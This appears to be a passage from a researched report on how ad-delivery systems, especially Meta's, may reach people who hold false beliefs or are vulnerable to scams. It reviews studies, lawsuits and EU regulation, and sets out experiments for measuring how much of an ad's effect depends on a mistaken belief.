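### Audiences chosen by belief

The Markup's *Probing Facebook's Misinformation Machine* (2020) describes the "suckers lists" that scammers once used to target vulnerable people by post. Facebook later offered advertisers what looked like a similar way to find such people. In 2020 Aaron Sankin, a reporter at The Markup, saw an advertisement for a hat that supposedly blocked radiation from mobile phones. According to a Facebook tool, he was shown it because he was interested in "pseudoscience".

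His colleague Maddy Varner confirmed that advertisers could choose this category when she bought an advertisement aimed at it. Facebook put the number of people in it at more than 78 million worldwide. The category had existed since at least 2016, when journalists recorded it among 52,000 others, and Facebook removed it as soon as Sankin asked about it. In 2019 the Guardian had reported on a smaller category, "vaccine controversies", with nearly 900,000 people, which Facebook also removed.

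The category recorded interest in pseudoscience, not belief in it, so someone who read about pseudoscience in order to debunk it could easily end up there, as Sankin did. A delivery system that learned from sales of the hat would be less likely to pick out such a reader, because people who know the hat is useless don't buy it. Removing the category may therefore have done little to protect people who believed in such products, since software that predicts sales could still find them, perhaps more accurately than the category did.

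But the category had a name, so a journalist could find it, buy an advertisement to prove that it worked, and embarrass the company into deleting it. A pattern in a model's predictions is much harder to expose. Outsiders could search Facebook's public library of advertisements, but The Markup found that the library did not show how advertisers had targeted their ads.

The "pseudoscience" category also made it easier to say who was responsible. An advertiser who picked it to sell a useless hat chose people for what he thought they believed. When the delivery system finds the same people instead, whether anyone manipulated them by targeting the advertisement depends on the definition of manipulation, as with the mistaken chicken producer. A scammer is to blame either way, because he means to deceive whoever responds.

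### Who sees harmful advertisements

Researchers have to collect advertisements from users' own screens to find out who sees scams. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues asked American Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements in their feeds for three months. The study ran from November 2021 to September 2022, and 132 participants supplied enough data. The researchers and their assistants classified 32,587 advertisements by hand, checking suspicious ones against the advertiser's website and customer reviews.

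They labelled 542 of these, or 1.8 percent, as deceptive, a category that included scams and misleading claims. Thirty-six participants accounted for 80 percent of the views of deceptive advertisements, while 60 accounted for 80 percent of the views of ordinary ones. Some of this difference would arise by chance because there were so few deceptive advertisements.

Deceptive advertisements made up a larger share of what participants born before 1980 saw than of what younger participants saw. The difference was 1.1 percentage points after controlling for sex, race and education. It arose partly because advertisers chose older audiences for deceptive advertisements more often than for ordinary ones.

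To isolate the effect of Facebook's software, Ali and colleagues looked only at the roughly one-fifth of advertisements whose buyers had left the audience open to all American adults. Older participants still saw 4.1 percentage points more clickbait. They also saw 1.1 points more deceptive advertisements, but that difference could be due to chance. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive advertisements than others did. This result was statistically clearer, but the study included only 16 Hispanic people.

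This is good evidence that delivery software can send harmful advertisements to some groups more than others without instructions from the advertiser. It is much weaker evidence that the software finds people with false beliefs, because age and ethnicity are not beliefs. Prices could produce the same pattern. If honest advertisers compete hardest for younger users, cheap advertisements will mostly win the auctions for older users. Ali and colleagues did not know what advertisers had paid, and they recorded only what people saw on computers, not on phones.

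The researchers asked participants about some of the advertisements they had seen. Participants disliked 49 percent of the deceptive ones and 29 percent of the ordinary ones, and were more likely to say that a deceptive one looked like a scam. Many viewers were therefore suspicious. About half the answers about deceptive advertisements expressed no dislike, but that doesn't show that those people would have sent money.

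County of Santa Clara cites two more recent investigations, which counted advertisers but not the people who saw their advertisements. Reset Tech, a research group, identified 22,320 Facebook pages that advertised health scams between 2023 and 2026, and found that Facebook had removed 5,339 of them for breaking its advertising standards. The Tech Transparency Project found 63 scam advertisers that Meta had approved to run political advertisements. They spent $49 million, and many used faked videos of politicians to offer government benefits that don't exist. One called itself "Senior Health Daily USA", which suggests that it hoped to reach older people but doesn't show who saw its advertisements.

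### Blocking scams in one country

Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, and Singapore has a similar rule. Meta found in tests that verification immediately cut scam advertisements there by as much as 29 percent. But many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked their advertisements in Taiwan, its system showed the advertisements more often to users elsewhere. Meta's staff wrote that the revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too.

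This is the clearest documented case of the system finding a new audience for scams without anyone instructing it to. The cause was a legal barrier, not what people believed. The documents don't show whether the system also moves scams away from people who have learned to recognise them, as in the Ohio schools example.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser in the world would cost it about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. According to the documents, it decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now brought in 70 percent of Meta's revenue. In the documents, the figure for 2024 was 55 percent.

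### Lawsuits and the European inquiry

After the first Reuters article, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. Stone said that the county's claim relied on reporting that "distorts our motives", according to the Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta over scam ads*. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, attributes to Reuters the finding that Meta knows which users are most vulnerable to scams and uses this knowledge to help advertisers reach them, but Reuters reported only that personalisation shows more scams to people who click on them.

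The difference matters legally as well as morally. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Santa Clara argues that by directing scams to the users most likely to believe them, Meta takes part in the fraud and is not merely a passive publisher. Three users who sued in September make a similar argument, alleging that Meta helped to create, place and target the advertisements that defrauded them (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). The Consumer Federation of America is contesting Meta's claim to immunity in its own case against Meta (MediaPost, 2026, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*).

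Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Meta over fraudulent investments. The judge found that federal securities law barred the claims, which leaves the argument about delivery open. In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

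In the most serious regulatory action so far, the European Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also found that millions of these advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The number of advertisements removed can't be compared with the 15 billion shown a day, because one advertisement can be shown millions of times.

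If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. On 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, that is roughly $12 billion, less than twice what Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scams in a year. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make scams easier to report, train its reviewers better and share warnings with banks. These measures would help keep scams off the platforms, but they would not change how the delivery system selects an audience for the scams that get through.

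## How to measure the part played by false beliefs in a working advertising system

Suppose two people buy the same "no added hormones" chicken after seeing the same advertisement online. One knows that no American chicken receives hormones and just likes the brand. The other thinks she has avoided hormones by choosing this brand. The platform records a view, a click and a purchase for each, so a researcher could not use these records to tell which buyer held the false belief, even with a million more of them.

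Online advertising relies on such records by design. One of its premises, according to Zard, is that watching consumers reveals what they react to better than surveying them does. That is probably right for predicting sales. But whether a buyer is mistaken depends on what she believes, so researchers have to ask her, or change the belief and see what happens to sales.

### The false-belief share

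Changing the belief leads to a simple measure, the false-belief share. This is the fraction of an advertisement's lift that disappears when people learn the facts:

false-belief share = 1 − (lift with the mistake corrected ÷ lift without a correction)

A platform could measure the part played by a false belief by randomly dividing people into four groups. Two groups see a notice from a regulator explaining that no American chicken receives added hormones, and two don't. Within each pair, one group sees the advertisement and the other doesn't. The purchase rates in the table are invented.

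| | No advertisement | Advertisement | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| Correction | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2 points |

The share is 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.6), or two-thirds. If a million people see the advertisement without a correction, it adds 6,000 purchases, and about 4,000 of them depend on the mistake.

The groups that see no advertisement are necessary because the correction lowers their purchase rate too, from 1.0 to 0.9 percent, because some regular customers were already buying the chicken for the same mistaken reason. Anyone who compared only the two groups that saw the advertisement would find a fall of 0.5 percentage points and wrongly attribute five-sixths of the lift to the false belief.

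The field studies of Mini-Wheats and Airborne could not produce this figure, because the FTC's orders removed the claims for everyone at once. Russo, Metcalf and Stephens's test measures only beliefs, so it could not produce the figure either.

Opposite reactions can partly cancel out in a single share. More than 30 percent of the shoppers in the chicken-label study offered a higher premium after reading the explanation, which would offset some of the shoppers who lost interest. The share is negative if the correction makes the advertisement work better, and above 100 percent if the advertisement puts informed people off.

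The shares of different mistakes can also add up to more than 100 percent. A shopper might buy the chicken only because she believes both that other brands use hormones and that this brand's birds live outdoors. Correcting either belief would lose the sale. If all the extra buyers were like her, each mistake would have a share of 100 percent.

### How many people the experiment needs

In the example, the two lifts differ by 0.4 percentage points. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level needs about 22,000 people in each of the four groups, or 89,000 in total. The group size is the sum of p(1 − p) for the four purchase rates (0.0454), multiplied by 7.85 (the constant for this significance level and power) and divided by the square of the difference (0.004²).

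Testing whether the advertisement works at all would take only about 11,000 people in two groups. Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain (2018), in *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook*, calculated how many more people are needed to compare lifts on that platform. If 5 percent of people buy anyway, detecting a lift of 10 percent takes a total audience of 54,068. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two campaigns' lifts takes 219,596, because there are twice as many groups and each has to be twice as large. The chicken experiment needs an even larger increase in audience because the difference between its lifts is smaller than the original lift.

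Detecting a difference also takes fewer people than measuring the share precisely. With 22,000 people per group, the margin of error around an estimate of two-thirds runs from roughly one-third to 100 percent. Narrowing it to ten points either way would take about 240,000 people per group.

All these figures for the chicken experiment assume that everyone sees the messages assigned to them. On a real platform, some people don't open the app, and the advertisement loses many auctions. If only a tenth of each group see the messages, the differences shrink to a tenth and the experiment needs about a hundred times as many people, or roughly 2 million per group. If the tenth who see the advertisement and the tenth who see the correction overlap only by chance, one person in a hundred sees both, and the experiment needs nearly 200 million people per group.

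A method called "ghost ads" largely avoids this problem. When the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the no-advertisement group, the platform records the win and shows the runner-up. Researchers can then compare people who saw the advertisement with people who would have seen it. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) cites a review of 432 Google experiments that used this method. If the platform showed the correction next to the advertisement, or next to the runner-up, 22,000 people per group would be enough again.

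Real advertisements are usually weaker than the one in the example, which raised purchases by 60 percent. *Close Enough?* (2022) analysed 1,673 experiments on Facebook and found that a quarter of them had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent lift. If an advertisement raised purchases only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, and two-thirds of that increase depended on a mistake, the four-group experiment would need about 690,000 people per group.

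Advertising's effect on spending is harder to measure than its effect on the number of purchases. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) describes a typical campaign by a large American retailer. The campaign cost 14 cents per person, and to earn a 25 percent return it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Spending averaged $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. An experiment with 2 million people would detect the 35-cent increase about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for an experiment with 200,000.

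The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reported a median confidence interval for the return on investment that was more than 100 percentage points wide. By the same arithmetic, a study would need more than 3 million people per group to show that two-thirds of the 35 cents depended on a mistake. Researchers studying a single claim would do better to count purchases of the product it advertises.

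### Three easier designs

The most direct approach is to correct the false belief for randomly chosen users, but this requires a platform willing to deliver the corrections. Other designs require less cooperation from the platform.

The best way to find out whether a delivery system shows an advertisement disproportionately to people who hold a false belief is to survey people before the campaign begins and then record who sees the advertisement. The survey could ask whether they believe other brands' chicken contains hormones. If 20 percent of the eligible audience hold that belief, and 40 percent of those who see the advertisement do, the system has doubled the proportion of mistaken people among viewers.

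With a no-advertisement group, the survey can also show lift separately for mistaken and informed people. Suppose it is 1.2 points for the mistaken 40 percent and 0.2 for everyone else, which averages 0.6. If learning the facts would lower the mistaken group's lift to 0.2 as well, the false-belief share is two-thirds. But people who worry about hormones may care more about food in general and like this brand for other reasons. If their lift would still be 0.5 points once they knew the facts, the share is just under half. The survey question may also give people the idea that chickens get hormones, though hiding it among questions on other subjects would help.

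Replacing the advertisement's text is easier still. For example, half the audience could see "no added hormones, like all American chicken". This measures the effect of the wording, which may differ from the effect of the mistaken belief. The longer phrase is duller, so it might sell less chicken even to well-informed people. Some people will also stay mistaken whatever wording they see, just as some still thought American Spirit less harmful after researchers edited the claims out of its packets. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate had a different side effect, since it sometimes produced arguments against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote.

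The last design informs people after they buy and lets them choose again. A shop could tell a random half of its customers about the hormone rule before their chicken ships, tell the rest something irrelevant, and offer everyone a free exchange. If 10 percent of the informed customers and 2 percent of the others switched, learning about the rule changed the choice of about 8 percent. An experiment could detect that difference with only about 135 buyers per group, because it leaves out the many people who never buy.

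But this counts all buyers, not just those the advertisement brought in. It also misses people who would have chosen differently at first but don't bother to change an order. The result also depends on the alternatives offered. In the experiment with sponsored books, for example, the only thing participants could swap their book for was a dollar.

### When a platform shows each version to different people

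Comparing two texts has another problem, which Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call divergent delivery. When an advertiser uses a platform's tools to test two advertisements, the platform randomly decides who is *eligible* to see each one. The delivery system then shows each advertisement to the eligible people it predicts are most likely to respond to it, so the two audiences can be quite different.

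Braun and Schwartz saw this happen in 2018, when they tested job advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram. They aimed every advertisement at users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4 percent of those who saw the ones for patrol officers. The gap is small, and they could detect it only because the platform reported results by sex. The platform doesn't report most of the information its software uses to choose an audience.

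Divergent delivery can make the worse advertisement look better. In one of their examples, the audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants". An advertisement built on words has a lift of 12 among Poets and 31 among Quants, and one built on numbers has a lift of 8 among Poets and 29 among Quants. The word advertisement works better for both groups. But the system shows it to an audience that is 42 percent Quants and shows the number advertisement to an audience that is 74 percent Quants, so the average lift is 20 for the word advertisement and 24 for the number advertisement.

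The same could happen with chicken. The system might show "no added hormones" to people who worry about hormones, and the accurate version to people who just buy a lot of chicken. Braun and Schwartz point out that adding a no-advertisement group for each version doesn't solve this. It makes each lift accurate for the people who saw that version, but the two versions still reach different kinds of people.

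Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, agree that this happens but don't regard it as a flaw. They say advertisers usually want to know how each version will perform in practice, with the audience the system finds for it. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time.

They had access to data that outsiders lack, including the 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise each user. In 3,204 lift tests, they found the groups with and without the advertisement well matched. They also checked 181,890 tests that compared versions of a campaign. In these, 22 percent of the differences between audiences exceeded a common threshold for a meaningful difference, compared with 0.16 percent in the lift tests. Many of these campaigns had different budgets or target audiences, which explains part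 of the imbalance.

Burtch and colleagues found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving every version the same budget, schedule and audience, choosing by hand where the ads appear, and setting the system to reach as many people as possible instead of finding buyers. In a test with these settings and more than 1.8 million views, they detected no imbalance. Few advertisers work this way, and only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions.

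These settings stop the system from targeting likely buyers, which is how it finds people with false beliefs. A test on a broad audience might therefore put the false-belief share at 20 percent when the share in the actual campaign is 60 percent.

A platform could avoid this trade-off by letting the system choose people for the original advertisement as usual, and only then assigning them at random to the four groups. The platform would also have to keep the system from adjusting to the results during the test. Otherwise, if people who have seen the correction buy less, the system might show them the advertisement less often, which would reduce the lift for a reason unrelated to viewers' beliefs. Advertisers can't set this up themselves, and Braun and Schwartz argue that platforms have little incentive to help them separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the effect of its audience.

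### Corrections that do too much or too little

A correction is also persuasion. A regulator's notice next to an advertisement may make people suspicious of the company, even if the notice only states a fact about chicken. Part of the fall in lift would then come from people who had no false belief but had become suspicious, and the estimated share of lift due to false beliefs would be too high.

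Researchers can check for this by showing some people an equally prominent notice from the same regulator about something irrelevant, such as how long to cook chicken. If that also reduces the lift, part of the correction's effect comes from seeing a notice at all. Researchers can also look at people who already knew the hormone rule. They learn nothing new from the correction, so if their lift falls from 0.3 to 0.2 points, something else must have caused the drop.

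Weak corrections cause the opposite error. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people often keep relying on misinformation even after acknowledging a correction. Suppose the notice convinces only half of the mistaken shoppers. The lift falls from 0.6 to 0.4 points, and the share due to false beliefs appears to be one-third when it is really two-thirds.

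If a survey after the correction shows that the number of mistaken people has halved, researchers can divide one-third by one-half to get two-thirds. This assumes that the people who ignored the notice would have reacted like those who believed it. That is doubtful, because the people who are hardest to convince may also care most about hormones.

The experiment also deliberately leaves some people mistaken. This is easy to defend when they might overpay slightly for chicken, but very hard when they might lose their savings. If the advertisement is a scam, the platform should remove it instead of measuring how much of its effect comes from false beliefs.

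### Deciding what counts as a mistake

It would be much cheaper to have people or a language model check the claims in advertisements and count the false ones. But this would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because claims like "additive-free" and "no added hormones" would pass the check. Missing misleading content of this kind can matter a great deal, as it did with the unflagged vaccine stories on Facebook.

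A better check would be to examine what viewers conclude from an advertisement. Researchers could ask a sample of them an open question, such as "What does this advertisement tell you about other brands?", and compare the most common answers with the facts. The comparison could also reveal false impressions that the advertiser never intended.

Someone still has to decide which conclusions are false. This is easy for hormones in chicken, which is a matter of regulation, but harder for American Spirit, because smokers' belief that the cigarettes are safer is unsupported but not disproved. A correction could tell smokers that there is no evidence the cigarettes are safer, or that they are just as dangerous as others. The second correction would probably reduce sales more, and so produce a higher false-belief share, but it goes beyond the evidence.

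Researchers can limit this problem by publishing the wording of the correction before the experiment, letting the company object to it, and reporting the share under more than one version. They could also study only mistakes about facts not in serious dispute, but that would leave out much advertising, including many claims about vitamins and most claims about beauty. A low share would also apply only to the mistake tested, and the same advertisement might depend heavily on a different one.

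### What platforms already let researchers ask

Meta and Google both offer "brand lift" tests, which poll users to measure how an advertisement changes what they think. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a 2022 study that used Google's version on YouTube. The researchers ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements, and viewers answered a quiz question within 24 hours. People who had seen a video were about 5 to 10 percent better at recognising the technique than a control group.

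Van der Linden and colleagues did something similar on Instagram. They aimed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34, then used Instagram's poll feature to ask about a made-up headline. About 60 percent of those who had watched the video recognised the manipulation, compared with 38 percent of the control group. The difference was about the same five months later.

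In the study, a thousand views of the video cost only $8.25, so outsiders can reach people cheaply, but their tools are limited. Instagram allowed only one question with two possible answers, and its advertising software did not let the researchers assign people to groups at random. The viewers they polled had all watched at least half of the video. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers showed the poll to about 45,000 people who had seen the video and 188,000 who hadn't. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which suggests that they were more engaged to begin with. This may explain some of the 21-point difference between the groups.

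A poll needs only one question with two answers to ask people whether other brands' chicken contains hormones, but it doesn't show what they go on to buy. Meta runs both surveys and lift tests, so it could presumably combine the two, while an outside researcher could not.

### Access to data in the European Union

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public archive of their advertisements. Each entry must include the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria the advertiser used to target it and how many people it reached. The entry must stay in the archive for a year after the advertisement last appeared.

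Such an archive would show that a company had advertised "additive-free" cigarettes and whether it had aimed the advertisement at a particular age group, but not who bought the cigarettes or what the buyers believed. It would also show little about an audience that the delivery system, rather than the advertiser, had selected. If an advertiser chose all adults and the system then showed the advertisement mostly to people who blame additives for cancer, the entry could still list all adults as the target.

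Article 40 goes further by letting researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include risks to public health and consumer protection. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 2025.

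Researchers could use this right to ask Meta for the results of past lift tests on health products, or for records of which users saw a certain advertisement. But the article covers access to data and doesn't clearly oblige a platform to run a new experiment. Without random corrections, researchers would have to combine the platform's records with their own surveys. They could then learn more about who sees an advertisement than about how much of its lift depends on a false belief.

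### Proving a banned technique under the AI Act

The EU also bans some manipulation by AI systems outright. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out element by element, applies only if all of these are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
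3. This causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The false-belief share is most relevant to the third element. A share of two-thirds is evidence that thousands of people bought something they would not have bought if they had known the facts. It is weaker evidence for the second element, because a company that exploits an existing mistake can argue that it didn't impair anyone's ability to decide. A survey showing that the advertisement had spread the false belief would help to rebut that argument.

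The share doesn't help establish the first element, because it measures results, not techniques. The word "purposefully" is especially hard to satisfy when a delivery system has found people with false beliefs without anyone instructing it to. Under the Act's preamble, a company doesn't have to intend harm, but common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A platform that knew the share was high would find it harder to deny a purpose, which gives it another reason not to measure the share.

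Harm depends on the product as well as the share. If 4,000 people each pay 30 cents too much for chicken because of a mistake, they lose $1,200 in total, and no one loses enough to notice. If 4,000 people each lose $500 to a fake investment, they lose $2 million. The same share could therefore support a case against the investment advertisement but be almost irrelevant to the chicken advertisement.

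A related ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. A false belief about chicken or cigarettes is not on this list, so prosecutors would have to show that a system exploited a listed vulnerability, such as old age or poverty, and that the false belief accompanied it.

The European Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025. According to Wiggin, the guidelines' examples of manipulation that could be illegal include chatbots that impersonate other people. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* reports that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, but quotes an official who said the guidelines are not legally binding. The limits of the ban will therefore depend on how courts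 interpret words such as "appreciably" and "significant".

Both bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal enforcement action over any banned practice by April 2026, when national authorities could not yet impose fines. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

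In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 of the AI Act, and new bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets the same maximum for manipulation, but a sale that depended on a false belief is much harder to recognise than a sexual image.
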